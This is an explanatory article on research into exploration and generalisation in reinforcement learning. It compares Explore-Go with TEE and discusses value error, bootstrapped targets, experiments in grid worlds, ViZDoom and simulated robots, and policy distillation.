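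The TEE agent tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent, had more varied experience in its replay buffer, and learned the best action in a larger share of the reachable states. Yet the Explore-Go agent did significantly better on both sets of test tasks, though the two performed similarly in training.

The 2023 replay study makes this result harder to explain. In that study, agents that acted optimally in more reachable states also did better in tests. That relationship did not hold here, even on reachable tasks, where acting correctly in more states should help most directly.

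One possible reason is that some states matter much more than others. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each starting from a different state, and 20 of the routes to the goal pass through the same doorway, including the route that starts there. An agent that makes a mistake only in the doorway, and gets stuck there, acts correctly in 99 states but solves only 80 tasks. An agent that makes mistakes only in five corners that no other route crosses acts correctly in 95 states but solves 95 tasks.

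Weltevrede and colleagues concluded that the important number is how many reachable tasks an agent can solve optimally. TEE's exploring workers reach many states but don't then practise solving the task from there, whereas Explore-Go's agent does so in every episode.

However, the comparison put TEE at a disadvantage. Weltevrede and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.1$ because it produced the most exploration, and treated the result as an upper limit on what TEE could achieve. But the setting that explores most doesn't necessarily generalise best. With nine workers acting mostly at random, the agent also got little practice at following its own policy to the goal.

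### How exploration can teach the wrong values

The October paper also warned that extra states could do harm if the agent learned the wrong values for them. Data augmentation works because the added examples have correct labels, but a Q-learning agent bootstraps its targets from its own estimates, which may be wrong.

Suppose an agent is two moves from the goal. Moving forward from state A leads to state B, and moving forward from B reaches the goal and earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct Q-value for moving forward is 1 in B and 0.9 in A. While exploring, the agent moves from A to B but then turns away. Its replay buffer therefore contains no example of moving forward from B, and the network has to guess the value of that action. Let the guess be 0.4, and let this be the highest estimate in B. If the target for moving forward from A then becomes the highest estimate in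 A, the error travels back another step:

| Step | Target from the exploratory data | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from A | $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ | 0.9 |
| Forward from the state before A | $0.9 \times 0.36 \approx 0.32$ | 0.81 |

More copies of the same exploratory steps wouldn't correct either target. Explore-Go treats A as a starting state, so the agent would follow its own policy from there. It would move forward in B, because that action has the highest estimate, and receive the reward. With repeated training, the two values would rise to 1 and 0.9.

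An estimate can also be too high. If the network's estimate for moving forward from B had been 1.3, the target in A would have been 1.17, which is more than the agent can earn. Q-learning is prone to this error because it always uses the highest estimate in the next state.

Wrong targets can also create new misleading links. In the cross, the position rule gives the correct action for all 16 pairs of colour and position. Suppose inaccurate values make "up" look best in the right arm of the blue task, where the correct action is "left". The position rule then fits only 15 of the 16 targets. To fit the last one, the network has to learn something like "go left from the right arm unless the background is blue". The wrong target therefore makes colour useful for predicting the action again, after exploration had removed that link.

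### The trade-off between coverage and accuracy

The October paper argued that even a few wrong targets could be harmful. An experiment in a later version of the preprint, *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), makes this claim look too strong. DQN trained in Four Rooms as usual, except that a small fraction of its replay buffer consisted of random transitions from the training tasks.

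Four Rooms is small enough to list every reachable state and calculate the best possible return from each, so Weltevrede and colleagues could measure the value error, which is the gap between the network's highest Q-value in a state and the true optimal value, averaged over all reachable states. Over 20 runs, the random transitions barely changed the training return, slightly raised the return on unreachable tasks, and increased the value error.

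So the agent generalised slightly better even though its values had become less accurate. The later preprint and the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026 therefore describe a trade-off in which training on more states breaks misleading links, but inaccurate targets introduce new ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the environment. An agent should generalise best if it trains on many states and has accurate values for them.

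In the same experiment, DQN with Explore-Go had a lower value error than ordinary DQN and did much better on the unreachable tasks. This fits the explanation, but Explore-Go simultaneously changes where episodes start, how much experience the agent discards and how often each state appears in training. On the journal's cover page, Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate or prove the trade-off.

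The closest thing to a direct test is in the appendix, where DQN with Explore-Go also trained on the steps from the exploration phase instead of discarding them. The value error rose and the agent generalised less well. By contrast, adding exploratory steps to ordinary DQN helped slightly.

A trade-off between wider state coverage and less accurate targets would explain both results. Ordinary DQN encounters few states late in training, so wider coverage could help it a lot. An agent with Explore-Go already trains on many states, so extra exploratory steps add little new coverage but still add inaccurate targets. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, though, because one added a small fraction of random transitions and the other added all the steps from more deliberate exploration.

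A cleaner experiment would keep the training states the same and vary only the accuracy of their targets. This should be feasible in Four Rooms, where the true optimal values are known. One network could train on the states that TEE visits using its own bootstrapped targets, and a second could train on the same states using the true values. If accuracy matters as much as the explanation implies, the second network should generalise clearly better.

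### Four Rooms with 200 training tasks

The main experiments in the later papers use a larger version of Four Rooms than the October paper, with 200 training tasks and 200 unreachable test tasks. The test is also harder than in the 2023 replay study, where only the doorways were new. In the later papers, every test task has a doorway pattern that didn't occur in training and a newly drawn goal, starting position and direction. Weltevrede and colleagues trained each agent for 8 million steps and ran each method 20 times.

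All the agents, including the ones without Explore-Go, received a bonus for exploring:

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_g(s,a)}} \quad \text{if this is the first time in the episode, and 0 otherwise}$$

Here $N_g(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ over all of training. If the agent has tried an action 100 times in a state, the bonus is 0.1 the first time it takes that action in that state in an episode and zero after that. This encourages the agent to look for rarely tried actions and discourages it from repeating the same one within an episode.

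The DQN agent learned two sets of values, $Q$ for the task's reward and $U$ for the bonus, and normally chose the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\, U(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of exploration. For Explore-Go's opening phase, it used $U$ alone, so it needed no extra network. PPO has no such separate values, so a second agent learned to explore from the bonus while the main agent learned the task.

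The comparison was fair to the ordinary agents because Weltevrede and colleagues tuned those agents' settings on a separate set of unreachable tasks, then used the same settings for the agents with Explore-Go. They chose only Explore-Go's own settings, such as $K$, afterwards. They considered values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and settled on 0.01 for both DQN and PPO, which suggests that a heavier bonus throughout training didn't help these agents with new layouts.

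Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO. But the agents learned more slowly with it, and PPO's return on the training tasks was lower. The improvement on new tasks therefore can't simply be a side effect of learning the training tasks better, which had been a possible explanation for some of EDE's results.

### More exploration without new starting points

Weltevrede and colleagues also repeated the comparison with TEE under conditions more favourable to it. Instead of random actions, the 50 workers used the exploration bonus with different weights, from 0.45 for the most exploratory worker to about 0.03 for the least. Weltevrede and colleagues chose this range because it did best on the validation tasks.

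TEE again explored a larger share of the state-action pairs than Explore-Go but did worse on unreachable tasks. Its value error was also significantly higher than Explore-Go's, and fell slowly to about the same level as ordinary DQN's.

A simpler alternative was to raise $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 for an ordinary DQN agent. This agent explored more and had a more varied replay buffer, but its value estimates were no more accurate. It learned more slowly and generalised less well than the agent with Explore-Go.

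These comparisons are good evidence that more exploration is not always better. They are weaker evidence that value accuracy explains Explore-Go's advantage, because neither alternative gives the agent new starting states. Explore-Go could be better because its agent practises complete routes from many places, as the October paper proposed, and its lower value error could be a by-product of that practice.

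The papers also measure accuracy differently. In the October paper, the TEE agent chose the best action in more states than the Explore-Go agent. The later papers report value error, on which TEE does worse. Both findings can be true. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the network estimates 0.5 and 0.4. Its value error is 0.4, but the agent still picks the better action. If the network estimates 0.85 and 0.9, its highest estimate equals the true optimal value, so the value error is zero, but the agent picks the worse action. The later papers don't establish which kind of accuracy matters for new tasks, and their version of TEE differs from the October version.

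The comparison also leaves out the complete version of EDE, which Weltevrede and colleagues describe as the best existing method that uses exploration to improve generalisation. They test only its TEE component, with a simpler exploration bonus, to separate the effect of continuous exploration from that of better exploration. The results therefore don't show whether Explore-Go would beat the complete EDE, with its ensemble and uncertainty estimates.

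The choice of $K$ made little difference to DQN or PPO within a broad range. Performance declined when $K$ was very small, presumably because the agent stayed close to its original starting points, and when $K$ was very large, because the agent spent most of each episode exploring and had little experience left to learn from.

### A first-person maze

In Four Rooms the agent sees the whole grid, but in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, it has only a first-person view. In the My Way Home scenario, the agent has to find a green vest in a set of connected rooms. The vest is always in the same place in the original scenario, but Weltevrede and colleagues put it in one of four places during training and one of 14 other places in the test. The agent can't move the vest, so all the test tasks are unreachable.

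They used APPO, a version of PPO in which many workers collect experience without waiting for each other, and a network with memory. The exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps, in episodes of at most 525 steps. A separate agent learned to explore using E3B, which replaces exact counts with an estimate of how different the current observation is from earlier ones in the episode. Counting wouldn't work well because the agent rarely receives exactly the same image twice.

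Over 20 runs, agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but those with Explore-Go were significantly better at finding the vest in new places.

This is encouraging because the argument about reachable states assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, whereas in ViZDoom it has to act on its history of observations. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that varied histories should help in the same way as varied states. Clearing the memory after the exploration phase is important because the agent would otherwise start with knowledge of the rooms it had just explored, which it wouldn't have at the start of a test.

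### Simulated robots

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated robots. In two of its environments, Finger Turn and Reacher, a robot must bring a particular part to a target whose location changes between episodes. The robot can't move the target, so a task with a new target location is unreachable from the other tasks. In many of the other environments, such as those where a robot must walk or run, only the robot's starting pose changes, and every task is reachable from every other.

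The October paper reported that Explore-Go improved test performance in both Finger Turn and Reacher when the agent received a short list of numbers describing the robot and its target. Those results came from 10 runs with SAC, an off-policy algorithm often used for robot control. In the later version, Weltevrede and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 runs and five training tasks per run. They found only a slight advantage, which they describe as having "questionable significance".

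The results were better when the agent received images and trained on 30 tasks. The baseline was RAD, which combines SAC with random image cropping, a common form of data augmentation. Over 10 runs, adding Explore-Go significantly improved generalisation in Finger Turn, but the evidence for Reacher was less clear. The gain in Finger Turn suggests that explored states can add something to cropping, which changes where things appear in the image but doesn't put the robot in new poses.

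The difference between numbers and images may arise because images contain many more details that could coincide with the right action in training, which would give Explore-Go more misleading correlations to break. But the two experiments also used different numbers of training tasks, so they don't establish this.

The October paper also tested agents in Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, where a robot has to run or walk. In both, agents did about as well in the test as in training, so there was no significant gap for Explore-Go to reduce.

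### Where starting from explored states should help

Most of these tests favour Explore-Go because the agent has to reach a particular state, such as the goal cell or the vest's location, and can do so from almost anywhere. Exploring first therefore creates a new and sensible task. This is less certain for other kinds of task. If a robot has to assemble a fragile device, random movements at the start may break a part, and the rest of the episode would then teach the robot very little about assembly.

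The environments were also fairly easy to explore. Random actions were enough in the cross, the October version of Four Rooms and the Control Suite. Weltevrede and colleagues chose their benchmarks because they were difficult to generalise in, though not necessarily difficult to explore. They also didn't compare many ways of exploring, so it's unclear which starting states would help most. Explore-Go made little difference in most of the more complicated Procgen games, possibly because the exploring agent was ineffective.

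All of these experiments come from the group at Delft University of Technology that developed the method. They cover grids, video games and simulated robots, but no physical robots or agents based on language models.

### Copying a policy on more states

In 2025, the same group studied ensembles of distilled policies, in which several new networks learn to copy a trained agent. Their work suggests another way to combine wide coverage with usable targets.

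Copying avoids the problem with states A and B. The new network's target for each state is the action the trained agent chooses there, which doesn't depend on an estimate for the next state. The developer can therefore label an unusual state reached by exploration as easily as one on the best route, by recording the action the trained agent would choose there.

However, the targets are only as good as the trained agent. Suppose an agent in the cross has learned to choose its actions by colour. In the blue task, it would give the label "down" in every arm. If a new network copied it in all 16 combinations of colour and position, only four of the labels would be correct, but colour would predict all 16. Copying the agent in more states would therefore reinforce the misleading link. If the agent had learned to act by position, all 16 labels would be correct. Explore-Go and distillation could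 therefore complement each other, because Explore-Go would train the original agent to act well in many states and distillation would pass those actions on to new networks.

Averaging several copies addresses a different source of error. Networks that start from different random weights can choose the same actions in the training states but different ones in a new layout. If four copies give "left" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, so the one unusual copy has limited influence. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the copies share, such as a colour-based rule learned from the same agent.

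In the 2025 experiments, copies trained on more varied states did better. Because their training doesn't use bootstrapped targets, this supports the claim that coverage itself helps. It doesn't show how much harm inaccurate values do.
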